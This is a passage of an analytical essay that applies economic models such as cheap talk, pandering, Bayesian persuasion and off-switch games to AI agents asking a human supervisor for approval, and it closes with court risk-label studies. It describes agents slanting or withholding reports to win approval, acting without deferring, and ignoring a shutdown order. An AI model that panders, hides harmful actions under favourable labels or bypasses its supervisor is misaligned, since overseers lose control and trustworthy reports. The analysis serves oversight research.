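
### When the supervisor can only approve or stop

Bob can vary how much he checks, but with a veto he can only approve an action or stop it. Suppose he wants to stop every action with a risk above 0.5, and the agent wants approval for everything up to 0.55. The agent then has a use for only two messages, one that gets the action approved and one that does not. On a ten-level form, it can use any level that Bob approves. The actions reported with the favourable message have an average risk of 0.275, so Bob approves them all, including those between 0.5 and 0.55 that he wants to stop.

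If the agent wants approval whatever the risk, it gives every action the report most likely to get that action approved. Bob then learns nothing from the report and has to decide as he would without one. Wolitzky lists this among the cases in which no equilibrium is informative.

Even such an agent can sometimes give useful comparisons. Wolitzky takes an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which a seller has two goods, a buyer will buy at most one, and the seller cares only about making a sale. The buyer's value for each good, and for keeping his money, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A claim that a good is excellent would be useless to the buyer. But the seller can truthfully say which good is better, since lying would not make a sale more likely. This comparison raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and also benefits the buyer. By the same logic, Bob may learn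 more by asking the agent to rank two fixes than by asking how risky each one is. Wolitzky doubts that the result is robust, because a seller who even slightly prefers to sell one of the goods might call that one better regardless. The result also requires the two goods to look alike to the buyer beforehand.

### Recommending what looks acceptable

*Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies options that do not look alike. An adviser recommends one of several projects, and a principal accepts it or falls back on an outside option, such as funding nothing. The two agree on how good each project is. Their only conflict is that the outside option is worth something to the principal and nothing to the adviser. An agent rewarded for completing tasks, but not for leaving things alone, would be in a similar position to the adviser's.

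Their numerical example also works for Bob's memory leak. The agent can rewrite the leaking module, which is worth 7 if it turns out well and 1 if not, or schedule nightly restarts, which are worth 6 or 4. For each fix, the two values are equally likely. The values of the two fixes are independent, and only the agent knows the true ones. Bob can also veto the recommendation and leave the service alone until a colleague looks at it, which is worth 5.25 to him.

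Suppose the agent always recommends the better fix. It then recommends the rewrite only when the rewrite is worth 7, and restarts only when the rewrite is a dud. In that case restarts are worth 6 or 4, an average of 5, and Bob would do better to wait than to accept them. He would therefore approve every rewrite and veto every restart schedule, even though restarts are the better fix on average before anyone knows the details (5 against 4). The agent gets nothing from a veto, so it would start recommending the rewrite every time, including the duds.

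Che and colleagues found an equilibrium between these extremes. Bob approves every rewrite the agent recommends and a quarter of the restart schedules. If the restarts are worth 6 and the rewrite is a dud, the agent recommends restarts, because a quarter of 6 is more than the dud's value of 1. If the restarts are worth only 4, the agent is indifferent, and it recommends the dud 40 percent of the time. This dishonesty makes its restart recommendations more persuasive, because it now recommends restarts less often when they are worth only 4. The average value of recommended restarts rises from 5 to 5.25, which is just enough for Bob to approve some of them.

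Bob approves 70 percent of all recommendations, including every rewrite. One in six approved rewrites is a bad one that the agent proposed despite knowing of a better fix. The approval record doesn't show this because Bob never saw the better fix.

Bob's average payoff is 5.7. If waiting were worth 5 or less to him, the agent would recommend honestly and he would get 6. Here, a better alternative to the agent's proposals leaves Bob worse off because he is harder to persuade, so the agent panders more. If waiting is worth more than 5.5, the agent can't persuade him and he vetoes everything.

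Che and colleagues considered several remedies. Bob could hand the decision to the agent, which would then always choose the better fix, for an average of 6. In their general model too, full delegation beats advice whenever the advice involves pandering. Bob could instead commit in advance to approving all rewrites and exactly a quarter of the restart schedules. The agent would then have no need to pander, and Bob's average would be about 6.09, but he would have to approve some restarts when he would rather wait. He could also pass the decision to an intermediary, presumably someone who values waiting less than he does. Che and colleagues proved that a well-chosen intermediary can do as well as the best binding rule. In the general model, however, even the best rule usually leaves some pandering.

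All three remedies rely on the agent and supervisor ranking the projects the same way. If the agent also preferred the wrong fix for reasons of its own, letting it decide could do far more harm than pandering does.

### Designing the report in advance

Cheap talk describes an agent that chooses its words case by case. Often, though, the company that builds the agent decides beforehand which cases will produce which report and writes that rule into the software. Economists call this setting Bayesian persuasion, after a 2011 paper by Kamenica and Gentzkow. The sender commits to a rule that the reader knows, and the reader draws the correct conclusion from each message. The sender influences the reader by choosing which cases share a message.

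Aybas and Turkel (2021), in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, studied a sender with only a few messages. The sender never gains from having fewer, but the reader sometimes does. In their example, a politician chooses which advertisements to show to which voters, and the same numbers can describe an agent's proposals. Out of 100 proposed changes to a system, 65 are harmful, 10 are good if the supervisor introduces them in stages, and 25 are good if he runs them at once. He approves either course only if he is at least two-thirds sure that it is the right one. The agent's developer gains equally from either approval.

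With three labels ("stage it", "run it" and "stop it"), the developer's best design gives "stage it" to the 10 changes that need staging and 5 harmful ones, and "run it" to the 25 changes that can run at once and 12.5 harmful ones. Each of these two labels is then right exactly two-thirds of the time, which is just enough for approval. The other 47.5 harmful changes get "stop it".

With two labels, "run it" can cover at most 37.5 changes, because the 25 good ones must make up at least two-thirds of the total. In Aybas and Turkel's solution, the other 12.5 are the 10 changes that need staging and only 2.5 harmful ones. The unsafe approval rate falls from 27 percent to 4 percent. The supervisor now runs the 10 changes without staging them, but with the payoffs in the example, he loses less from this than he did from the harmful changes.

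| Design | Changes approved, out of 100 | Harmful changes approved | Reader's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labels | 52.5 | 17.5 | 43.75 |
| Two labels, with staged changes under "run it" | 37.5 | 2.5 | 56.25 |
| Two labels, with staged changes under "stop it" | 37.5 | 12.5 | 31.25 |

The last row weakens the case for fewer labels. The developer can get the same number of approvals by putting harmful changes under "run it" and the ones that need staging under "stop it", which leaves the supervisor worse off than with three labels. Aybas and Turkel acknowledge that the sender may have more than one best design in this example, and that slightly different preferences would make one or the other the only best design. A supervisor who demanded fewer labels could therefore be better or worse off, depending on details he is unlikely to know. If his interests matched the developer's,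 he would never want to limit its messages.

In a later version of the paper, Aybas and Turkel give credit ratings as a real example of labels stretched to the reader's threshold. They cite Griffin and Tang's 2012 study of 916 collateralized debt obligations, which are bundles of debt sold in slices of differing risk. On average, 75.5 percent of a deal got the top rating, AAA, although the rating agency's own model supported only 63.4 percent. Among the AAA slices of deals issued before April 2007, just 1.3 percent met the agency's published standard for AAA, and 92.5 percent met only the standard for the next grade, AA. The figures fit the theory but cannot show that the agency was following the best design for persuasion.

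### What a veto is worth when the proposer controls the information

In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023), one party both makes the proposal and designs the test that informs the veto holder. A proposal might be the size of a change to a system, with 0 for no change. The proposer wants a change of 1. The veto holder's ideal size is θ, which neither side knows at the start. His loss is the square of the distance between θ and the size of the change made, so he accepts any proposal up to twice his expected θ, at which point it is no better for him than no change.

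Suppose θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the proposer's loss is also squared. Then the proposer's best test reports only whether θ is above −1/3.

| What the parties learn about θ | Proposal | Share approved | Veto holder's average gain over no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None that he would accept | 0 | 0 |
| The veto holder alone learns it exactly | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.148 |
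| Both learn it exactly before the proposal | Twice θ, up to 1 | 1/2 | 0.125 |
| Both learn the result of the proposer's best test | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

In the second and fourth rows, the veto holder faces the same proposal. When he knows θ, he accepts it only if θ is above 1/3. When he knows only that the test came out positive, his expected θ is 1/3, which is just enough for him to accept a change of 2/3. He would have stopped half of the changes he approves this way if he had known θ. He has a working veto, understands the test correctly and rejects a third of all proposals, yet on average he is no better off than if the proposer had never come to him.

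More labels would not change this, because Kim and colleagues proved that no test serves the proposer better than this one with two results. Moving the boundary would change it, even if the test still had only two results. For the same proposal of 2/3, a test that reports whether θ is above 1/3 gives the veto holder the whole 0.148. The outcome here depends on who decides where "pass" begins. A developer that sells an agent together with the checks that certify its work holds both of the proposer's powers in this model.

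### How well the assumptions fit AI agents

Nobody can observe an agent's b directly. If training rewarded only approval, the agent would be like the seller who only wants a sale. Penalties for false reports, or for harm discovered later, would bring its interest closer to the supervisor's, but how close depends on how often someone finds the harm. A tester could estimate the bias by having independent experts rate the same actions. If the agent regularly labeled actions "low" that the experts rated near the middle of the scale, that would suggest a bias of this kind, because honest mistakes would produce labels that are too high as well as too low.

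In Crawford and Sobel's model, the supervisor knows the agent's bias, b, and allows for it when interpreting the labels. A supervisor of AI agents may not know the bias, because the agents may be built on different AI models and an update can change an agent's bias without changing its labels. "Low" may then cover a third of the scale one week and half of it the next.

People also discount messages less than the theory predicts. In the laboratory study *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, people played this kind of game, and the senders' messages were more informative than the theory allows even in its most informative equilibrium. Receivers also relied on the messages more than predicted. Average payoffs were still close to the prediction, so the extra trust did the receivers little harm, probably because the senders were more honest than they had to be. A supervisor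 may trust an agent in the same way, but training on approvals doesn't ensure that the agent will be as honest.

The assumption of commitment fits some agents better than others. When fixed software computes a risk level from a command, it follows a rule set in advance, as the persuasion models require. A summary that a language model writes afresh each time is not guaranteed to follow such a rule, and Wolitzky considers the assumption inappropriate in many settings. Supervisors can also commit through software. A list of commands that the system approves automatically commits the supervisor not to reconsider each one, much like the binding rule in *Pandering to Persuade*. However, whoever writes the list needs to know the agent's bias to choose the right commands.

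The models of cheap talk above also allow only one report, whereas Bob can ask questions. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017), in *Straight Talk*, showed that a long exchange can improve on a single message in Sobel and Crawford's game when the bias is between 1/8 and about 0.35. In the upper part of that range, a single report is worthless. Longer conversations produce larger gains but take more of the supervisor's time.

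### Evidence the supervisor can check

The results change most when the agent can withhold information but cannot falsify it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces this second line of theory to Grossman and Milgrom, who in 1981 studied reporters with verifiable information. Suppose the agent can prove the risk of any action, for instance by attaching the exact command and the result of a trial run. It will do so for its safest actions, because the supervisor will then treat them most lightly. The supervisor can infer that any action without proof is not among the safest, so the agent gains by proving the next safest ones too. The argument repeats until only the most dangerous actions come without proof, and the supervisor can treat missing proof as a warning. In this model the agent's bias helps the supervisor, because the agent provides evidence in order to look safe.

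The same reasoning applies to the veto example. According to Kim and colleagues, a proposer that knew θ and could prove facts about it would want to reveal every θ above 1/2, where it can get its full change of 1 accepted. The two-result test would then unravel. If θ were fully revealed before the proposal, the veto holder's average gain would rise from 0 to 0.125. Kim and colleagues add an exception. If the proposer learns θ only after fixing its proposal, an equilibrium survives in which it reveals only whether θ is above the old boundary. An agent that settles on a plan and then gathers supporting evidence is in roughly that position.

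Unraveling also depends on a supervisor who knows what evidence the agent could have produced and treats its absence as bad news. If an agent reports three passing tests, the supervisor has to know that it could have run a fourth, and has to ask for it or veto the change. If proof is sometimes impossible to produce, silence has an innocent explanation, so unraveling stops partway and agents with the worst results can still withhold them. A supervisor can avoid relying on these inferences by reading the evidence in a record that the agent does not write, which leaves the agent less to withhold.

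## Models in which extra messages reduce deference or attention

An agent with no stake in approval can still leave its supervisor with little control, and a larger vocabulary can make this worse. In the off-switch game (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), an AI system with the same goals as its user can act, ask or switch itself off. If the user is rational and has all the system's information, the system never does worse by asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the user has as much information as the system.

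In Garber and colleagues' version, the state of the world is random, and the agent and the supervisor each observe part of it. The agent then carries out its action at once, waits for the supervisor, or switches itself off. If it waits, which counts as deference, the supervisor either lets the action go ahead or switches the agent off. Both sides get the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action happened. The researchers look for the pair of rules, one for each side, with the highest average payoff.

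### The File Deletion Game

In their main example, a supervisor wants to delete some files. His computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only he knows which. The agent has code for the job, written for one version or the other, and only the agent can tell which. The four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it yields 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
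|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens to the files) | +5 |

Suppose the agent cannot send messages and always waits. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so the supervisor stops it. On version 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so he approves. The average payoff over all four combinations is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

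The agent and supervisor do better if the agent runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. Legacy code then contributes 3 − 1. The supervisor stops modern code on version 1.0 and approves it on 2.0, which contributes 5, so the average is 7/4. This is the only best pair of rules. It works partly because the agent, by waiting, tells the supervisor that the code is modern. The drawback is that the supervisor can no longer stop legacy code on version 2.0.

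If the agent can now send one of two messages, "legacy" or "modern", it waits every time and the supervisor approves only the code that fits his version. The average rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2, the highest possible with this table. Here a richer report improves both the outcome and the supervisor's control. But the supervisor could also tell the agent which version he has and let it decide alone, in which case the average is also 2 and he never uses his veto.

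### One more label, far less waiting

Garber and colleagues prove that extra messages never lower the best joint payoff, because both sides can ignore what they do not need, as with Blackwell's finer reports. Garber and colleagues also prove that extra messages can reduce deference, since in some games giving the agent one more message makes it wait less.

Their example can be restated in terms of faults in a computer system. The agent sees which fault has occurred. Faults X and Y each occur in 1 percent of cases, and Z occurs in the other 98 percent. The supervisor sees which of four equally likely conditions the system is in. Each cell of the table gives the value of the agent's repair multiplied by how often the fault occurs. The average payoff is the sum of the cells in which the repair goes ahead, divided by four.

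| | Fault X | Fault Y | Fault Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| Condition 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| Condition 3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| Condition 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The penalty for a single wrong repair is 1,000 for X or Y, because these faults are so rare, and about 1 for Z.

With one label for everything, the agent always waits, and the supervisor approves only in condition 4. With two labels, the best rule is to use them for X and Y and to repair Z without asking. With three labels, the agent again always waits.

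| Labels | How often the agent waits | Average payoff | Cases in which a harmful repair goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 7.5 | 0% |
| Two | 2% | 9.875 | 49% |
| Three | 100% | 10.375 | 0% |

With only two labels for three things, the agent uses acting at once as the third label. This does only slightly better than always waiting and putting Y and Z under one label, which would average 9.75. Garber and colleagues have 1 where the table has 1.5, and with their figure these two rules tie. The higher figure makes acting at once the only best rule. As X and Y become rarer, the agent waits less often, and the frequency of waiting can get arbitrarily close to zero.

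Always deferring is guaranteed to be compatible with the best payoff only when the agent has a separate message for each thing it can observe, though fewer are enough if some observations call for the same decisions whatever the supervisor knows. An agent that reads thousands of lines of logs has far more possible observations than any form has labels, so a designer cannot count on this guarantee. Even when the guarantee holds, it means only that some best pair of rules has the agent always waiting. If an action is good whatever the supervisor knows, the agent does equally well by acting at once, and does better if asking reduces the payoff even slightly.

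Giving the supervisor more information can also make the agent defer less. In a variant of the File Deletion Game with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the agent always waits if the supervisor can see only the first digit of the version number, and the average payoff is 1. If the supervisor can see the full version number, the average payoff rises to 4/3, but the agent runs one of its two types of code without asking.

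### Payoff and control as separate aims

Garber and colleagues object to the supervisor having less say, even if the best rules give both sides more of what they want, because the payoff in the model may leave out part of what he wants. He may also be wrong about the numbers. Suppose a repair of fault Z in condition 1 does fifty times as much harm as both sides believe. With two labels, the average payoff falls from 9.875 to about −2.4, because nobody asks the supervisor. With one label or three, the payoff does not change, because he would have stopped that repair anyway.

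A developer who chose a vocabulary by task performance would pick two labels over one, and would miss the loss of control unless they also counted how often the agent waits. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference a separate aim and ranks it above task reward, so that no gain on the task can outweigh a loss of deference. He proves that such an agent defers in the single-round game with private information. In the File Deletion Game without messages, it would wait even with legacy code, which would lower the payoff by 3/4 per round.

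These results assume a supervisor who works out what it means that the agent is asking. Garber and colleagues also consider one who ignores this, and for him extra information can lower the payoff itself. Take three equally likely conditions and an agent that sees A or B with equal chances:

| | Agent sees A | Agent sees B |
|---|---|---|
| Condition 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Condition 2 | +2 | −3 |
| Condition 3 | −4 | −4 |

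If the supervisor can recognise only condition 3, he approves in the other two, where the average is slightly positive. The agent asks when it sees A and switches itself off when it sees B, so the average payoff is (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2. If the supervisor can tell all three conditions apart, he stops everything in condition 2 because its average is negative, although the agent would have screened out the bad half, and the average payoff falls to 1/3.

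### What the model leaves out

Asking takes no time or effort in this game, but it does in practice. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) points out that the best agent will then sometimes act without asking when it is fairly sure about a plan. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that if messages carry a penalty and the machine is certain of what the human wants, it never defers. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an agent may not value learning, or may not be sure that asking would teach it the person's real preferences.

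The supervisor in the game also makes no mistakes. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, calculate how mistakes affect deference. Suppose the agent's beliefs about the value of an action follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The supervisor knows the true value u, but approves only with probability 1/(1 + e^(−u/β)), so a larger β means more mistakes. Waiting is then best for the agent exactly when

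|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

With σ = 2 and β = 1, the agent waits whenever μ lies between −2 and 2. Doubling β narrows this range to between −1 and 1. A format that confuses the supervisor can therefore make the agent less willing to ask him, however much information the format contains. Agrawal and colleagues also show that agents that would each wait when working alone may not wait when working together.

It is unclear how often real agents will meet situations like these. Garber and colleagues ask whether their examples are natural. They also prove that finding the best pair of rules is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every large case. A trained agent may settle on a different rule that defers more or less.

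### Withholding detail from an inattentive reader

A long report can cause mistakes because a tired supervisor may skip the wrong parts. Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) asked in *Attention Management* when a well-meaning sender should leave something out for this reason. In their model, the sender cares only about the quality of the reader's decision. The reader also cares about the effort of taking in information, and can ignore any of it.

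They prove that full detail is best for every decision problem only if there is a single issue, meaning that the truth has just two possible values, such as "safe" and "harmful". The reader may then learn more or less about that distinction, but he has no other to attend to. With three or more possible values, he may attend to the wrong distinction, and the sender may do better by leaving out some of the detail that would distract him.

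Their follow-up, *Optimal Attention Management* (2020), has an example with a teacher and a student. The answer to each exam question is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student may answer with any number from −1 to 1, and he loses the square of its distance from the right answer. Attention also reduces his payoff by κ times the squared distance that his beliefs move, where his beliefs are the probabilities he assigns to the three possible answers.

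Suppose the three answers are equally common and κ is 0.7. The student distinguishes two messages only if the squared difference between his responses to them is at least κ times the squared distance between the beliefs they produce. For a definite "true" and a definite "uncertain", the squared difference between responses is 1, which is less than the required 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. So if the teacher explains everything, the student learns only enough to rule out either "false" or "true", answers 2/3 or −2/3, and has an average squared error of 0.22.

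The teacher can improve on this by reporting about one in seven of the true and false questions as uncertain. The word "uncertain" then moves the student's beliefs less, which lowers the 1.4 to 1, and he finds it worthwhile to take in everything she tells him. He gets the misreported questions wrong and all the others right, for an average squared error of 0.09.

This result depends on how much effort attention takes the student (κ). If κ is 0.5 or less, full detail is best. Above about 0.86, the teacher should present uncertain questions as true or false, and above 2 the student learns nothing, whatever the teacher does. The result also assumes that the teacher doesn't care how much effort the student makes. His total loss, including effort, rises from 0.38 to 0.45 when she withholds detail, so he would prefer the full explanation even though he partly ignores it. A company that wants few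 bad approvals and does not count its engineers' fatigue is in the teacher's position.

The example is a poor template for approval requests. An agent that followed it would report some actions it knew to be harmful as "unclear", and squared error does not account for how much is at stake. The designer would also have to know κ for each supervisor and trust the agent's goals, since an agent that benefits from approval could use the same permission to hide whatever it wanted.

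A different model, in UCLA Economics' *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, leads to more usable advice. A sender who shares the reader's goal should give a firm recommendation when the right action is clear-cut and full information in the intermediate cases. The reader then pays closer attention to the intermediate cases and makes better decisions overall, although the sender still decides which cases are clear-cut. For Bob, this would mean a plain "stop" for a command that wipes a disk, and the changed lines for a configuration edit where the right action is less clear.

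Letting supervisors choose their own level of detail may not solve the problem. In experiments reported in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?* (Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues, 2020), people could pay to make a task less demanding. They offered more when accuracy earned them more, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had correctly judged the effort of paying attention. Experience and feedback did not necessarily remove the error.

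### Coarse messages and a supervisor who can ask back

A one-shot form has to serve every supervisor in every situation, whereas a question can depend on what the supervisor already knows. In the earlier example with faults X, Y and Z, suppose the agent always waits and can answer only "yes" or "no". The supervisor asks whether the fault is X in condition 1, Y in condition 2 and Z in condition 3, and approves if the answer is yes. In condition 4 he approves without asking. The average payoff is 10.375, the same as with three labels.

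The agent also learns from his question which condition the system is in, so it could now decide alone and do equally well. Asking back gives the supervisor control only if the agent must wait for his decision after it answers.

Theorists have studied longer exchanges of this kind as agreement protocols. Robert Aumann, in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), proved that if two people start from the same beliefs and then receive different information, their estimates of a probability must be equal if those estimates are common knowledge (both know them, both know that both know them, and so on). Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, in *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), showed that if two such people announce their estimates in turn, each revising after hearing the other, they agree after finitely many steps, provided there are finitely many possibilities.

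Even the words "approve" and "stop" can be enough. Suppose the checkout service can be in any of nine equally likely states and is actually in state 1. A restart loses 3 in states 3 and 4 and gains 2 in the others, so it is worth approving if the chance of harm is below 40 percent. The agent knows only which of the groups 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 contains the true state. Bob knows only which of the groups 1–4, 5–8 and 9 contains it.

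The agent puts the chance of harm at one in three and recommends "approve". It would have done so in any state, so Bob learns nothing. His own estimate is one in two, so he answers "stop". The agent learns from this that the state is in 1–4. If the agent's own information had been 4–6, it would now know that the state is 4 and would change its recommendation. It repeats "approve", so Bob can rule out state 4. His estimate falls to one in three, and he approves. With a one-shot form, he would have stopped the restart. In state 4, the exchange ends with both sides saying "stop".

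An agent and its supervisor can agree on a risk without pooling what they know. Suppose a restart is harmful only if exactly one of two queues is full. Each queue is full half the time, the agent sees one, and the supervisor sees the other. Both put the risk at 50 percent, so they agree immediately and learn nothing from each other. If the agent said whether its queue was full, the supervisor would know whether the restart was harmful. A supervisor who can ask about facts is therefore better off than one who can only exchange risk levels with the agent.

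The older theorems also require both sides to reason perfectly. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel, Gupta and Roth, 2025) replaces this requirement with calibration. Roughly, events that a party calls 70 percent likely must happen about 70 percent of the time, even among only the cases where the other party made a particular statement. In one of the paper's protocols, a model states its prediction, the human replies only with the action he would take, and they repeat this until they agree. The number of rounds they need does not grow with the number of possible outcomes. Calibration is still a strong demand on a tired supervisor, and the protocol, like the rest of this theory, assumes honest reports.

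The replies available to the supervisor also affect whether the agent obeys. Freedman and Gleave describe a game of 100 rounds in which an agent can take action a, worth −1, or action b, worth 1, but does not know these values. It proposes a, and the supervisor can refuse only by ordering it to shut down. The agent infers from the order that a is bad, but with 99 rounds left it does better to ignore the order and propose b. A third reply, "wait", lets the supervisor refuse the action and keep the agent running. If the supervisor orders a shutdown when "wait" is available, the agent can infer that nothing else is worth doing, so it has no reason to disobey.

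Emmons and colleagues (2025) found a related benefit in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. A well-meaning assistant can have reasons to interfere with what a person sees, and one of them disappears if the person can tell the assistant what he prefers. But each reply takes time. Freedman and Gleave remark that an assistant that asked before picking up every mug would need so much attention that it would be practically useless.

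## Field evidence on risk labels in courts and child protection

American courts and child-protection agencies have used coarse risk labels for years, so their records show how people use such labels in real decisions. Judges often see a label soon after an arrest, when they decide how the accused person will wait for trial. They can release the person on a promise to return or demand bail, and those who can't pay stay in jail. Many courts use a formula to estimate the risk that the person will miss a court date or be arrested again. A judge who hears "moderate risk" is in a similar position to a supervisor who reads an agent's report, except that the formula gains nothing from the judge's decision. It therefore lacks the bias that reduces the number of informative labels in Crawford and Sobel's model, although the officials who choose the cut-offs may have aims of their own.

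### Cut-offs as natural experiments

To test whether a risk label itself affects judges, researchers can compare defendants just above and just below the cut-off between two labels. Judges treat "high risk" defendants more strictly than "moderate risk" ones overall, but this doesn't show that the label matters, because the first group really is riskier on average. In Kentucky in 2011, court officers scored defendants on such things as missed court dates and pending cases. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The officer then phoned a judge and gave the level but not the score. The judge therefore heard "moderate" for a defendant with 13 points and "high" for one with 14, though the two were nearly alike.

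Regression discontinuity is the statistical method for making such comparisons. Researchers plot the share of people who receive a certain decision against the number of points. They fit one curve to the cases below the cut-off and another to the cases above it, then measure the gap between the curves at the cut-off. If nothing else changes abruptly there, the gap is the label's average effect on cases close to the cut-off. The effect may differ for someone with 2 points or 20.

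Bo Cowgill applied this method to COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in *The Impact of Algorithms on Judicial Discretion* (2018). COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and are grouped into three categories, so he could compare detention for defendants just above and just below a cut-off. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, cites his result as evidence that a change of label alone affects criminal proceedings.

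Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, in *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, compared over ten thousand court records from before and after Broward County, Florida, adopted COMPAS. People with a low score were much less likely to be sentenced to confinement than comparable people had been before, and people with a high score were much more likely. This fits Cowgill's finding, but other changes in the county's courts could also have affected the results, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the category from the effect of the score behind it.

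### The label and the recommendation in Kentucky

A risk label often comes with advice on what to do. In Kentucky, the effect of the advice can be separated from that of the label, because judges already had the risk levels when a June 2011 law added a recommendation. The law recommended release without requiring money, which Albright calls lenient bail, for low and moderate risk, and made no recommendation for high risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

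Albright studied about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, while the formula stayed the same. The table gives the percentage-point jump in the share of defendants who got lenient bail when the total falls from just above a cut-off to just below it.

| Cut-off | What the judge hears differently | Jump before the law | Jump after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low/moderate (5 or 6 points) | The label | 7.9 | 9.9 |
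| Moderate/high (13 or 14 points) | The label and, after the law, the recommendation | 6.5 | 12.7 |

At the upper cut-off, the jump grew by 6.2 percentage points. Defendants with a score of 14 got lenient bail 16 percent of the time, so this is an increase of about 40 percent. Part of it may have come from judges who began considering the risk level only after the law, because before then they didn't have to hear it. Albright uses the lower cut-off, where the recommendation is the same on both sides, to estimate that judges considered the level in about 80 percent of cases before the law (7.9 divided by 9.9). Allowing for this leaves 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, an increase of 30 to 40 percent.

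The lower cut-off also gives the best estimate of a label's effect apart from the recommendation attached to it. After the law, "low" and "moderate" carried the same recommendation, yet defendants just inside "low" were 9.9 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just inside "moderate". The estimate at the upper cut-off is less reliable because the share of defendants with an earlier felony conviction rises there from around 40 to 60 percent, which could account for some or all of the 6.5-point jump before the law.

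Judges also heard about the alleged offence and the defendant on the phone, so they could in principle make distinctions that the label did not. They did so among "low risk" defendants, where the share given lenient bail fell steadily as scores rose from 0 to 5 points. Among "moderate risk" defendants, who had 6 to 13 points, the share hardly changed. Albright's likely explanation is that judges can easily recognise someone with almost no criminal record on a short call, while several risk factors take longer to discuss and weigh. The details made up for the coarse label in the easiest cases, but judges treated the moderate group much as if they had heard only the label.

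The recommendation changed decisions even when it told the judge nothing new. Albright looked at people arrested for minor offences who had no points at all, and whom any judge would have recognised as low risk. Their rate of lenient bail still rose by about 15 points from a base of 66 percent. Albright explains this by blame. In a simplified version of the model, a judge demands money when

(chance of misconduct) × (cost to the judge of a visible mistake) > (chance of detention) × (cost to the judge of detaining someone)

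Suppose that a demand for money leads to detention half the time and that detaining someone is a loss of 1 for the judge. If misconduct by a released defendant is a loss of 4, the judge demands money whenever the chance of misconduct is above 12.5 percent. If the recommendation halves the loss from misconduct, because the judge can point to the law, the threshold rises to 25 percent even though the judge's estimate of the risk hasn't changed. An approval prompt labeled "recommended: approve" could similarly make a supervisor more willing to approve, by making a bad approval partly somebody else's fault.

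Whoever sets the cutoff therefore has considerable influence. The recommendation covered about 90 percent of the cases, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32 percent. A cutoff that matched their earlier practice would have been at 4 points instead of 14, with no change to the risk formula.

Judges nevertheless kept considerable independence. In cases covered by the recommendation, lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31 percent, so judges still demanded money in roughly half of them. A brief for the American Constitution Society (2018) found that the reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools. Demanding money less often does not necessarily keep many more people out of jail, since some defendants would have paid. The jump at a cut-off shows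 that some decisions depended on the risk label or the recommendation rather than on the case, but it does not show that the decisions on either side were wrong.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a set of scores that many American courts use when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violence with a yes or no. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, clerks calculated the scores and recommendation for every case from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. This assignment was effectively random, so any systematic difference between the two groups comes from the printout. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*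 (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the first real-world randomised trial of such scores.

Judges in both groups had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard from lawyers about the defendant's job, family and ties to the area. The printout also listed the criminal history behind the scores, so it had more fields than the single-word report in Kentucky and included some of the evidence.

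In the 1,891 cases from the first year, the printout made almost no difference to the overall result. Judges released 705 people without a demand for money in each group, out of 943 cases without the printout and 948 with it. Some individual decisions did change, as a later analysis of the same trial shows. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compare the decisions with the recommendations, and their counts give these shares of defendants who had to pay:

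| Recommendation | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Release without payment | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Demand payment | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| All cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The recommendation changed decisions in both directions, and the changes cancelled out. Judges who saw it made the decision it recommended 75.5 percent of the time, compared with 69.9 percent for judges who never saw it, so seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 points. The 75.5 percent figure alone would therefore overstate how much judges relied on the formula. Similarly, a supervisor who approves nearly every agent action labeled "low risk" may not be relying on the label, since he might have approved the same actions without it.

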